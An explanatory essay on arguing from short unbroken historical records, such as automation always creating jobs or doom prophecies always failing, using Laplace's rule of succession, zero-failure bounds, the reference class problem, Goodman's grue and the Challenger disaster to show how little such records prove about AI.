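# Small-sample historical regularities that never failed and their use in arguments about AI

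## What is an argument from an unbroken record?

An argument from an unbroken record starts from a set of past cases that all turned out the same way and concludes that the next one will too. Philosophers call the basic form simple enumerative induction. Henderson gives its schema in *The Problem of Induction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy): every observed A has been B, so the next A will be B. Such arguments are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where direct evidence about long-run effects is scarce and writers turn to earlier technologies and forecasts. The records they cite are usually short, often with fewer than ten cases.

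One of the two best-known records concerns work. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (April 2026) follows the pattern through mechanised farms, electrified factories, cash machines and office computers. The article qualifies its headline by adding that AI may take over the abilities that kept human labour necessary in every earlier wave, and that history cannot show what happens then.

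The other record is of failed prophecies. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, also from April 2026 and published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War the Western public has expected one technology after another to destroy civilisation, that none has done so, and that fear of AI is the latest in the series. He does not infer that AI is safe, but advises judging each prediction on its technical merits and remembering how large the audience for such predictions is. The political scientist John Mueller is less patient with the alarm. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares a current estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade with older warnings, such as Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

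People also use both records as slogans. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" and concludes from it that technology makes lives better. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

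1. Every past case of kind K had outcome O.
2. The cases listed are a fair sample of K.
3. AI is a case of K.
4. The cases are numerous enough, and independent enough of one another, for the strength of the conclusion.

Therefore AI will have outcome O.

Most writers state only the first premise and leave readers to supply the rest. A different kind of error threatens each.

A single counterexample refutes premise 1, at least when K and O have fixed meanings, but often they don't. In the Quartz article, O is that a wave of automation creates more jobs than it destroys. Mills uses a different outcome in *On Technology*, an older Manhattan Institute commentary, where he writes that over 130 years of labour-saving invention, an average of about 95 percent of the people willing and able to work have had work. Schlott's outcome is better lives. The number of jobs can grow while unemployment rises,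 if the labour force grows faster still, and both figures can be good while many people's lives get worse. Anyone who switches to another outcome whenever a case doesn't fit can keep a record unbroken indefinitely. This is a form of selection after the fact, which means choosing the cases, the pattern or the definition of success once the outcomes are known.

Selection after the fact also threatens premise 2, since a writer can pick the cases as well as the definition. So does survivorship bias, which means treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. In a dispute Henderson describes, Donald Williams and David Stove argued that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so any given one probably does. Critics replied that this holds only for random samples. Defenders answered that one may rely on a sample without knowing that it is random,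 but conceded that one may not if there is positive reason to think the sampling method favours some cases. Historical lists give plenty of such reasons. People remember striking cases and look for ones that suit their point, and no one would survive to record a correct prophecy of human extinction.

Premise 3 is about the reference class, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. AI belongs to several. It is a labour-saving technology, and there have been hundreds of those. It is also an attempt to build machines that can do most of what human workers do, and that class has no past cases if, as Quartz argues, each earlier wave of technology took over only specific, bounded tasks. The doom record has a similar problem. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) places forecasts of AI catastrophe in a line with *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two warnings from the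 late 1960s and early 1970s about overpopulation and exhausted resources. But Recht also calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", since they describe what well-funded companies are trying to build. He means this as a criticism of the forecasters, but it is also a reason to doubt that their predictions belong in the same class as Paul Ehrlich's prediction of famine. Companies are spending trillions of dollars to build the AI in these scenarios, while nobody was trying to cause a famine.

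Premise 4 covers the number of cases and their independence. The tractor, the electric motor and the computer all spread through the same American economy, and if some shared feature of that economy explains why jobs recovered each time, the three recoveries are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. The usual mathematics of induction also assumes that observations are exchangeable, like draws from an urn, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. Henderson notes that this is a natural way to formalise the idea that the past resembles the future. The assumption fails if the danger follows a trend. Landau-Taylor himself accepts that technology's power to destroy grows with time, and writes of a possible techno-apocalypse, "Surely we are closer today than in 1918." Anyone who agrees with him cannot treat a false alarm from 1932 and an alarm from 2026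 as exchangeable.

### Weighing a record in numbers

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. In an unbroken record it is 100 percent by definition, whether the record has four entries or four thousand, so the base rate alone is no guide to how far anyone should trust the record. For that, one needs three further terms from the theory of probability that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

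posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone takes a coin from a drawer, knowing that it is either fair or two-headed, and tosses it four times. It lands heads every time. A two-headed coin was certain to do that, while a fair coin had a chance of ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, so the likelihood ratio is 16 in favour of the two-headed coin. The probability that the coin is two-headed also depends on the prior.

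| Prior that the coin is two-headed | Posterior after four heads | Chance that the fifth toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 51% |

In the first row, the prior odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent. In the second row, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are 16 to 999. The chance of a fifth head is the probability that the coin is two-headed plus half the probability that it is fair. After the same record of four heads in four tosses, a fifth head is therefore very likely in the first case and only slightly more likely than not in the second.

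The low prior might come from a base rate. If one in a thousand coins in the drawer is two-headed, the reference class "coins in this drawer" gives a 0.1 percent chance that this coin is two-headed, while the reference class "tosses of this coin" gives four heads out of four. Both are legitimate, and Bayes' rule is a way to use them together instead of picking the one that suits the argument.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis, and much of the argument about jobs depends on which rival is chosen. Isaacson, in *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*, an essay for the Aspen Institute from about 2015, reasons that if machines destroyed more work than they made, nobody today would still have a job. Mills similarly writes that if labour-saving technology were "inherently a net job destroyer", unemployment should have risen throughout history. The record is overwhelming evidence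 against that hypothesis, since two centuries of growing employment would be almost impossible if every machine reduced the total number of jobs. But someone who worries about AI may instead think that machines which take over some tasks leave people plenty of others, while a machine able to take over nearly all tasks would not. If that is true, we should expect the same history of growing employment. The likelihood ratio between this view and Isaacson's optimism is therefore close to 1, and even a long record does little to separate them.

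### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any step from observed cases to unobserved ones. As Henderson reconstructs the argument, the justification would have to be either a proof or an appeal to experience. No proof is available, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf of bread is poisonous. An appeal to experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point at issue. Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck.

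Russell's chicken gives no particular reason to reject a comfortable record about AI, because Hume's doubt applies to all reasoning from experience. It counts just as heavily against a forecast of danger that extrapolates from the recent growth of AI capabilities, or against the belief that the floor will hold tomorrow. All forecasting uses the past, so a doubt about every forecast cannot be a reason to prefer one to another. Russell thought that the principle of induction could not be proved from experience and that people must accept it on its own evidence or give up justifying their expectations. If they accept it, "probability is all we ought to seek", and each further case without a failure makes the next one more probable. The practical question is how much support a given record gives.

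Russell makes two points that are more useful here than his example of the chicken. A general law is always less probable than its next instance, since the instance can occur even if the law is false. In the second row of the coin table, for example, the chance that the next toss is heads is 51 percent, but the chance that the coin can only land heads is 1.6 percent. So "technology always creates jobs" is a much riskier claim than "this technology will create jobs", and writers who assert the general law rarely need it. Russell also points out that probability depends on the data one has. Someone who had seen many white swans and concluded that all swans were probably white would have reasoned soundly, even though black swans exist. But someone who also knew that colour varies a great deal within many animal species would have had reason to trust the same sightings less.

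Suppose a chicken is weighing two hypotheses, that the farmer keeps it as a pet and that he is fattening it for the table. Food in the morning is almost certain under both, so each feeding has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a thousand feedings leave the odds roughly where they began. Finding out what happened to last year's chickens would change the odds more.

### Strong and weak conclusions

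People draw two different conclusions from unbroken records, and often switch between them without saying so. The strong conclusion is that the feared outcome will not happen. Isaacson draws it when he writes that today's "latter-day Luddites are also wrong", and so does the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026) in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, subtitled "The world will not be unemployed." The weak conclusion is that the record should lower one's estimate of how likely the feared outcome is. Landau-Taylor draws roughly this conclusion, since he allows that technology may destroy civilisation at some point and asks only for a higher standard of argument.

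The strong conclusion requires much stronger evidence than the weak one. If someone starts with the 10 percent estimate that Mueller criticises, or odds of 1 to 9, and the record of failed prophecies has a likelihood ratio of 2 against catastrophe, the probability falls to about 5 percent. With a ratio of 10, it falls to about 1 percent. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000, which is perhaps where "it will not happen" becomes fair as ordinary speech, takes a ratio of 111. Any ratio above 1 is enough for the weak conclusion. The strong one needs either very powerful evidence or a prior that was already low, and in the second case the conclusion rests mostly on the prior, which needs its own defence.

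A failed prediction also counts for more if it was made confidently. Morgenthau said he did not believe anything could be done to prevent a nuclear war, and decades of peace between the nuclear powers are strong evidence against a forecast like that. Mueller complains that the current alarmists are "more cagey" because, if humanity is still here in ten years, they can say they were 90 percent right. He has a point. Survival has a probability of 90 percent if their 10 percent estimate of extinction is correct and 100 percent if there is no danger, so a quiet decade gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. Someone who began the decade evenly divided between the two views should end it about 53 percent confident that there was never any danger. One more quiet decade should therefore make sceptics only slightly more confident.

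## How much can a short run without failures show?

The Quartz list of automation waves has four entries, from mechanised farms to office computers. Suppose that each is one case and that each created more jobs than it destroyed. Statisticians have two standard ways to measure what such a run shows. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774, gives the probability that the next case will go the same way. After four successes, that probability is 83 percent, so the chance of failure is 17 percent. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence level. For four successes, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 53 percent.

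### The rule of succession

Laplace assumed that every case has the same unknown chance of success, p. He treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The rule follows in three steps.

1. For a given p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ.
2. The average of pⁿ over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n+1). This is the chance of n straight successes for someone who has not yet seen any cases.
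3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n+1 straight successes is 1/(n+2). Dividing this by the chance of n straight successes gives the chance that the next case succeeds, once n have:

1/(n+2) ÷ 1/(n+1) = (n+1)/(n+2)

After four successes the answer is 5/6, which leaves a 1 in 6 chance of failure. The same division gives the chance that the next m cases all succeed:

(n+1)/(n+m+1)

Four successes therefore give a 5 in 10 chance that the next five cases all succeed, and a 5 in 25 chance for the next twenty. The probability falls towards zero as m grows. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote an example from Augustus De Morgan in which 100 instances have all gone one way and 1,000 remain. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, traces this to the prior. Evidence can concentrate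 probability near p = 1, but a uniform prior gives no probability to the exact value p = 1, so no number of successes can raise the probability of "always" above zero.

### The zero-failure bound

The bound needs no prior. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1−f)ⁿ, which shrinks as f rises. The 95 percent bound is the value of f at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

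(1−f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4, the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47, so the bound on the failure rate is 53 percent. A process that fails 53 percent of the time would still get through four cases without a failure one time in twenty.

Longer runs allow a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−f) = −2.996, and when f is small ln(1−f) is close to −f, so f is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and restricted it to n above 30. For very short runs, the rule gives a bound that is much too high. Browne, in a published comment on zero-numerator problems, found that 3/(n+1.7) comes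 within 1 percent of the exact bound for every n above 3.

| Successes without a failure | Chance that the next case fails (rule of succession) | 95% zero-failure bound | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 53% | 75% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 12% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3% |

The 53 percent figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A failure rate of 16 percent fits the record far better, because it would produce four straight successes about half the time. Quoting 53 percent as the chance that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates would misuse the figure.

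A medical case shows the harm this can do. The newborn daughter of the decision analyst James Smith was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that figure, Smith, Winkler and Fryback calculated in *The First Positive* (2000) that she had a 1.7 percent chance of having the disorder. But in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that the calculation should use their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, which drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test. With that estimate the chance was 5.3 percent, about three times as high as the cautious figure had suggested.

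### How much depends on the prior

Laplace's uniform prior gives even odds that the failure rate is above 50 percent and no chance that it is exactly zero. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed instead giving half the prior probability to the hypothesis "this never fails" and spreading the other half uniformly over all failure rates. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys published a similar rule a year later.

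Four successes are certain if the thing never fails, and have a probability of 1/5 under the uniform half of the prior (step 2 above). The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which raises the probability of "never fails" from 1/2 to 5/6. A failure next time is possible only under the uniform half, which now has probability 1/6, and there Laplace's rule gives failure a chance of 1/6. The overall chance of failure next time is therefore 1/36, or 2.8 percent, compared with 17 percent from Laplace's rule alone. After n successes, this chance is 1/(n+2)².

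Haldane gave "never fails" a prior probability of one half, but other values are possible. If the prior probability is g, the chance of failure on the next trial after n trials without one is (1−g) / ((n+2)(ng+1)). Wagenmakers and colleagues give this formula, which corrects a slip in Haldane's original.

| Prior probability of "never fails" | Chance of failure after 4 successes | Chance of failure after 24 successes |
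|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 17% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 2.8% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Laplace's prior suits someone who knows nothing except the list of outcomes. De Morgan called this "pure induction" and regarded its results as minimum probabilities, which other knowledge could raise. Laplace accepted that his rule did not apply where background knowledge suggested a general law. Jeffreys, who was thinking of scientific laws, thought the rule hardly ever matched what people believe. After ten successes, it gives only even odds that the next eleven cases will all succeed. He wrote that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) describes how he reserved part of the prior for the outcome always occurring and an equal part for it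 never occurring. Someone who knows of many physical laws without known exceptions has a reason to do the same.

Costa objects that the size of the reserved share is arbitrary, since no data can determine it. But setting it to zero is also a choice. Critics faulted the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic for giving every universal law a probability of zero. Jaakko Hintikka and others later built systems in which such laws can have a probability above zero.

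For the history of technology, a share as large as Haldane's is hard to defend without some explanation of why the outcome has to recur. An economist might argue, for example, that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which other people then have to make. Most of the support for the conclusion would then come from the economics, and the four cases would add fairly little. Someone who expects generalisations about societies to meet an exception sooner or later should use a figure nearer the top of the table.

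Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to contain no information, so asking for one doesn't avoid the choice. Winkler and colleagues compare some of these and find that they disagree badly when there are no failures. One of them, a U-shaped curve that also bears Jeffreys's name, gives a 10 percent chance of failure after four successes. The gap can be enormous in long runs. *A Natural Law of Succession* (Ristad 1995) proposes a rule that gives the next sunrise the same probability after 1,911 sunrises as Laplace's rule does after 1,826,213.

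A better estimate uses what is known about similar cases. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. If the radiologists start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95 percent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 percent, the 167 patients bring their estimate down to 0.022 percent. A uniform prior would give 1 in 169, or 0.59 percent, about 27 times as high.

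### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a vehicle or a crew. The 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, ended when Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that at the managers' rate NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

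The 24 flights alone could not support anything near the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The zero-failure bound for 24 flights is 12 percent, or roughly 1 in 9, and the rule of succession gives 1 in 26. Even Haldane's generous prior gives 1 in 676, about 150 times the managers' rate. NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000.

The 24 safe flights also did little to settle the managers' dispute with the engineers. They had a probability of 99.98 percent if the managers were right and 79 percent if the engineers were right, a likelihood ratio of only 1.27 in the managers' favour. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers', so that one failure was much stronger evidence than the 24 successes before it.

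NASA officials defended the figure of 1 in 100,000 by arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. According to a NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency had given up formal risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimated risks were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid public concern. Bryan O'Connor, who later directed Shuttle operations, instead gave the official figure as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, but 24 flights could not support that either.

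The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had looked at a larger reference class. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate to a little below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, even 1 in 100 per rocket meant about 1 in 50 per flight. If an analyst had given this estimate as much weight as a record of one loss in 50 flights, adding 24 safe flights would have lowered it to 1 in 74.

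The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss in every 68 flights. The close match with 1 in 74 is partly luck, because the weight given to the older rockets was a guess and the Columbia accident had nothing to do with booster joints. Still, the engineers' figure was the right order of magnitude. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39 percent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

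The average over 135 flights also obscures how the risk changed. In 2011 collectSPACE, a space-history website, carried a newspaper report of a NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. On those figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was 7 percent. NASA made the calculation knowing what had gone wrong, and a study just after the accident had estimated the risk at 1 in 78. But the clean record could not have ruled out even the highest of these estimates, since 1 in 9 is about 11 percent, just under the 12 percent bound.

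### Near misses

A count of successes treats all 24 flights as alike, and NASA knew that they were not. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments against the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) tabulated the rings' condition flight by flight. Hot gas had eroded at least one ring on 12 of the 24 flights, including only one of the first nine but 11 of the next 15. (The boosters from one early flight sank before anyone could inspect them.) Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

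These figures make the managers' estimate look much less plausible. If erosion occurs on about half of all flights, an overall loss rate of 1 in 100,000 requires that no more than about 1 in 50,000 flights with an eroded ring end in disaster. NASA had seen 12 such flights, and the zero-failure bound for 12 cases is 22 percent.

The managers drew a different lesson. On one flight in 1985 the gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to the full radius, so the managers spoke of a safety factor of three. The argument has some merit because a system that takes damage and survives has shown some strength, and people often cite near misses as proof that safeguards work. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

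Either reading can be right, depending on whether the designers expected the damage. A fire that the sprinklers put out is some evidence that the sprinklers work, because they are designed to put out fires. The O-rings were not meant to erode. Erosion was therefore very improbable if the engineers understood the joint and quite likely if they did not, so it was strong evidence that they did not. A safe landing was probable either way, so it was weak evidence about their understanding. And if they did not understand the joint, they had no reason to expect the next erosion to stop at a third.

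The same inspections also linked damage to cold. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. These counts cover the joints between booster segments, the type that leaked on Challenger. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C), and no earlier flight had launched with joints below 53°F (12°C).

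A change of definition can also remove near misses from a record. Inspectors found cracks in many turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts such a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. Feynman wrote, "With this definition no engine has yet failed." A reader of any unbroken record should ask what the people who compiled it would have counted as a failure, and how close the successes came to failing.

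### Correlated cases

The rule of succession and the zero-failure bound both assume that the cases are independent once the failure rate is fixed, as tosses of a bent coin are. Cases that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If one shared condition, such as fast growth in consumer demand, decided the outcome of all four automation waves, they amount to a single test. For a single success, the rule of succession gives a 33 percent chance of failure next time, and the zero-failure bound is 95 percent.

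Most real records lie somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause. Statisticians often describe them by an effective number of cases. If every pair of cases has correlation r, the average of n outcomes is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, 24 cases are worth about 4.3, and no number of further cases can bring the total above 1/r, which is 5. The formula is only a rough guide for a run without failures, because it concerns averages. There is also a more awkward difficulty: an unbroken record cannot reveal r, since outcomes that never vary give no sign of whether they would vary together. An estimate of r has to come from knowledge of what caused the successes.

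The Shuttle flights shared a joint design and fairly mild launch weather. A hundred more launches at 70°F would have given NASA very little evidence about a launch at 31°F. The successes didn't make the vehicle safer, either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011), a NASA analysis, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and that it fell substantially only after the two accidents had exposed them. Yet Feynman found that NASA often accepted a known risk in flight reviews because the Shuttle had already flown with it and come back.

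Thiokol had based its joint on the Titan III's and also relied on that rocket's record. By 1984, Titans had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. If those were a thousand independent tests of the same thing, the rule of three would put the failure rate at 0.3 percent per joint or less. But each rocket had several joints, all built to one design, so there were fewer independent tests. The Titan joint also had tightly fitting insulation that kept most of the gas away from the ring, while the Shuttle joint had only putty. In March 1984, George Morefield, the chief engineer at another booster contractor, reminded NASA of the Titan record but said he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

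Correlation between cases makes the Quartz list look shorter, even leaving aside the separate problem of how to divide history into cases. Cash machines and office computers both came from the fall in the price of computing. If they count as one case, the list shrinks from four entries to three, the chance of failure next time rises from 17 to 20 percent, and the bound rises from 53 to 63 percent.

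## What counts as one case, and is AI another?

Merging cash machines with office computers raised the chance of failure by only three percentage points. Other ways of dividing up the same history change that chance far more, and the history doesn't determine which division is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Hájek describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), one can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

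Challenger's last launch can be counted as a Shuttle flight, a class with no failures in 24 earlier flights, or as a solid-fuel rocket flight, a class with about one failure in 25. It was also the first Shuttle launch with booster joints below freezing, a class with no record. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But someone has to decide how many cases are enough, and a NASA manager who thought 24 flights were enough would have chosen the Shuttle class, which gave the worst answer. Narrowing also has no natural stopping point, since a detailed enough description of any event fits only that event.

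Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of the main theories of probability, including the theory that probability is a degree of belief, though it is often thought to affect only the theory that probability is a frequency. In his view, probabilities are always relative to a description. Challenger had one probability of failing given that it was a Shuttle flight and another given that its joints were frozen, but no probability of failing apart from any description. He concedes that this leaves open which of these probabilities a person should act on.

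Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make thousands of similar predictions and can check them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit would apply to the effect of AI on employment, which is an individual case.

### Counting technological revolutions

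Kevin Drum's 2018 Mother Jones blog post, *The Robots Are Coming! But Not For a While*, counts one technological transformation in recent history, the Industrial Revolution. Economists more often count general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and make many other inventions possible. *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2017) reports that some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with more dispute, computing. The same three economists' 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*, lists 24, starting with the domestication of plants. A count of individual inventions would reach many thousands.

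The table assumes that every past case turned out well and applies the two measures used for the Quartz list.

| What counts as one case | Past cases | Chance that the next one fails (rule of succession) | 95% zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialisation as a whole | 1 | 33% | 95% |
| Steam, electricity, computing | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Quartz's waves of automation | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 3.8% | 12% |
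| Individual inventions (say 1,000) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The chance of an exception falls more than 300-fold from the top row to the bottom. Drum writes that a "sample size of one provides no evidence" about later transformations. That is a slight exaggeration, because on Laplace's assumptions a single success lowers the chance of failure from 50 to 33 percent.

The list of 24 looks like a good compromise, but its boundaries are vague. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asks why the wheel and the engine qualify if the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing do not. Bekar and colleagues accept that the difference is one of degree. They think the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that it did not become one on any definite date. They prefer a long list because they want to study how such technologies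 interact. That is a sensible aim for a theory of growth, but it makes the list a poor count of independent tests, since electricity made the computer possible and the computer made the Internet possible.

Many of the entries also have little to do with jobs. Ten of the 24 are older than the factory, and nobody knows how bronze affected employment. Lasers meet the definition too, but Bekar and colleagues point out that they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. Counting a technology that never threatened many jobs adds a success to the record without testing the regularity.

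The bottom row has two further problems. Among thousands of inventions, some almost certainly destroyed more jobs than they created, so the record at that level is probably not unbroken. The row also counts past inventions separately but treats AI as one case, although AI consists of many inventions too. Suppose AI is about as big as one of the four Quartz waves, and each wave, including AI, consists of 250 inventions. After 1,000 past successes, Laplace's assumptions give a 20 percent chance of at least one failure among AI's 250 inventions, whereas the 0.1 percent applies only to the next invention. The 20 percent is not directly comparable with the 17 percent for whole waves, because one failed invention matters less than a failed wave.

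### Green, grue and machines that need minds

People who agree on the number of cases can still disagree about what they are cases of. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines roughly as follows: a thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

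Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial depends on the language one starts from. It seems artificial to us because its definition includes a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need a date to define "green", and would find it just as artificial. So the form of a statement does not show whether its instances support it.

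Drum's argument about jobs has the same structure. He says that industrial machines replaced muscle but still needed people with brains to run them, and that the new jobs came from there. Compare two generalisations:

- Machines create new jobs.
- Machines that still need human minds to run them create new jobs.

If Drum is right about the past, every machine in the record fits both generalisations. Only the first covers a machine that needs no human mind.

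The same problem arises when engineers train AI systems. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network might have learned the intended rule, or one that swaps the two labels whenever that pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly. They propose preferring rules that depend on as few features as possible, and prove that, given enough examples, such rules carry over to new situations if the features that the true rule or the learned rule depends on are distributed roughly as they were in the examples. All other features may differ wildly.

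Preferring rules with few features favours "machines create new jobs", which ignores whether a machine needs a human mind. But the theorem gives no guarantee in this case. If new jobs appeared because machines needed human minds, the true rule depends on a feature that stayed constant throughout the record and would change with a sufficiently capable AI. Simplicity is a reason to start with the shorter generalisation, but it has to be weighed against whatever else economists know about where jobs come from.

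Goodman answered that people are right to extend words to new cases when they have successfully extended those words before. He called such words entrenched. "Green" has a long history of use in predictions and "grue" has none. That settles the case of emeralds but not of AI, because "machine" and "needs someone to run it" are both ordinary descriptions with long histories. Under Goodman's rules, when two well-supported hypotheses conflict and neither has the better entrenched terms, the record doesn't justify extending either one. Philosophers are still proposing other answers. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) equates the statements worth extending with the best current scientific models, which would leave the choice between the two descriptions to economics.

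Optimists can fairly object that this lets pessimists dismiss the historical record too easily. Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some respect, and a pessimist can always claim that this difference is the one that matters. The red pixel is a bad reason to expect a network to fail, because nobody can explain how a pixel would make it mistake cats for dogs. The need for human minds is a better candidate for a difference that matters, since employers hire people to do what machines cannot. That need also varies between occupations, so economists can check what happened to employment where machines took over most of the thinking.

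### A fraud with a perfect record

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates the problem with a fictional fund run by Bernie Bankman. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144 percent of what they put in. The fund's Spokesperson calls it pure observation that the next investors will too, and dismisses every doubt as theory. An Epistemologist replies that the past payments would look the same whether Bankman is investing well or running a Ponzi scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money. To predict future payments from past ones, the Spokesperson has to assume something about what is happening inside the fund. He assumes that Bankman is honest, but he hasn't observed this any more than the doubters have observed that Bankman is dishonest.

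A Scientist in the dialogue suggests generalising only within the context of past observations. The Epistemologist answers that choosing the context also takes theory. All measurements of the electron's mass come from past years, for example, yet nobody refuses to extend them to next year. He agrees that simple extrapolation is right for the electron, which has no known parts and for which there is no other relevant evidence. A fund, by contrast, has owners, accounts and investors who can all leave at once.

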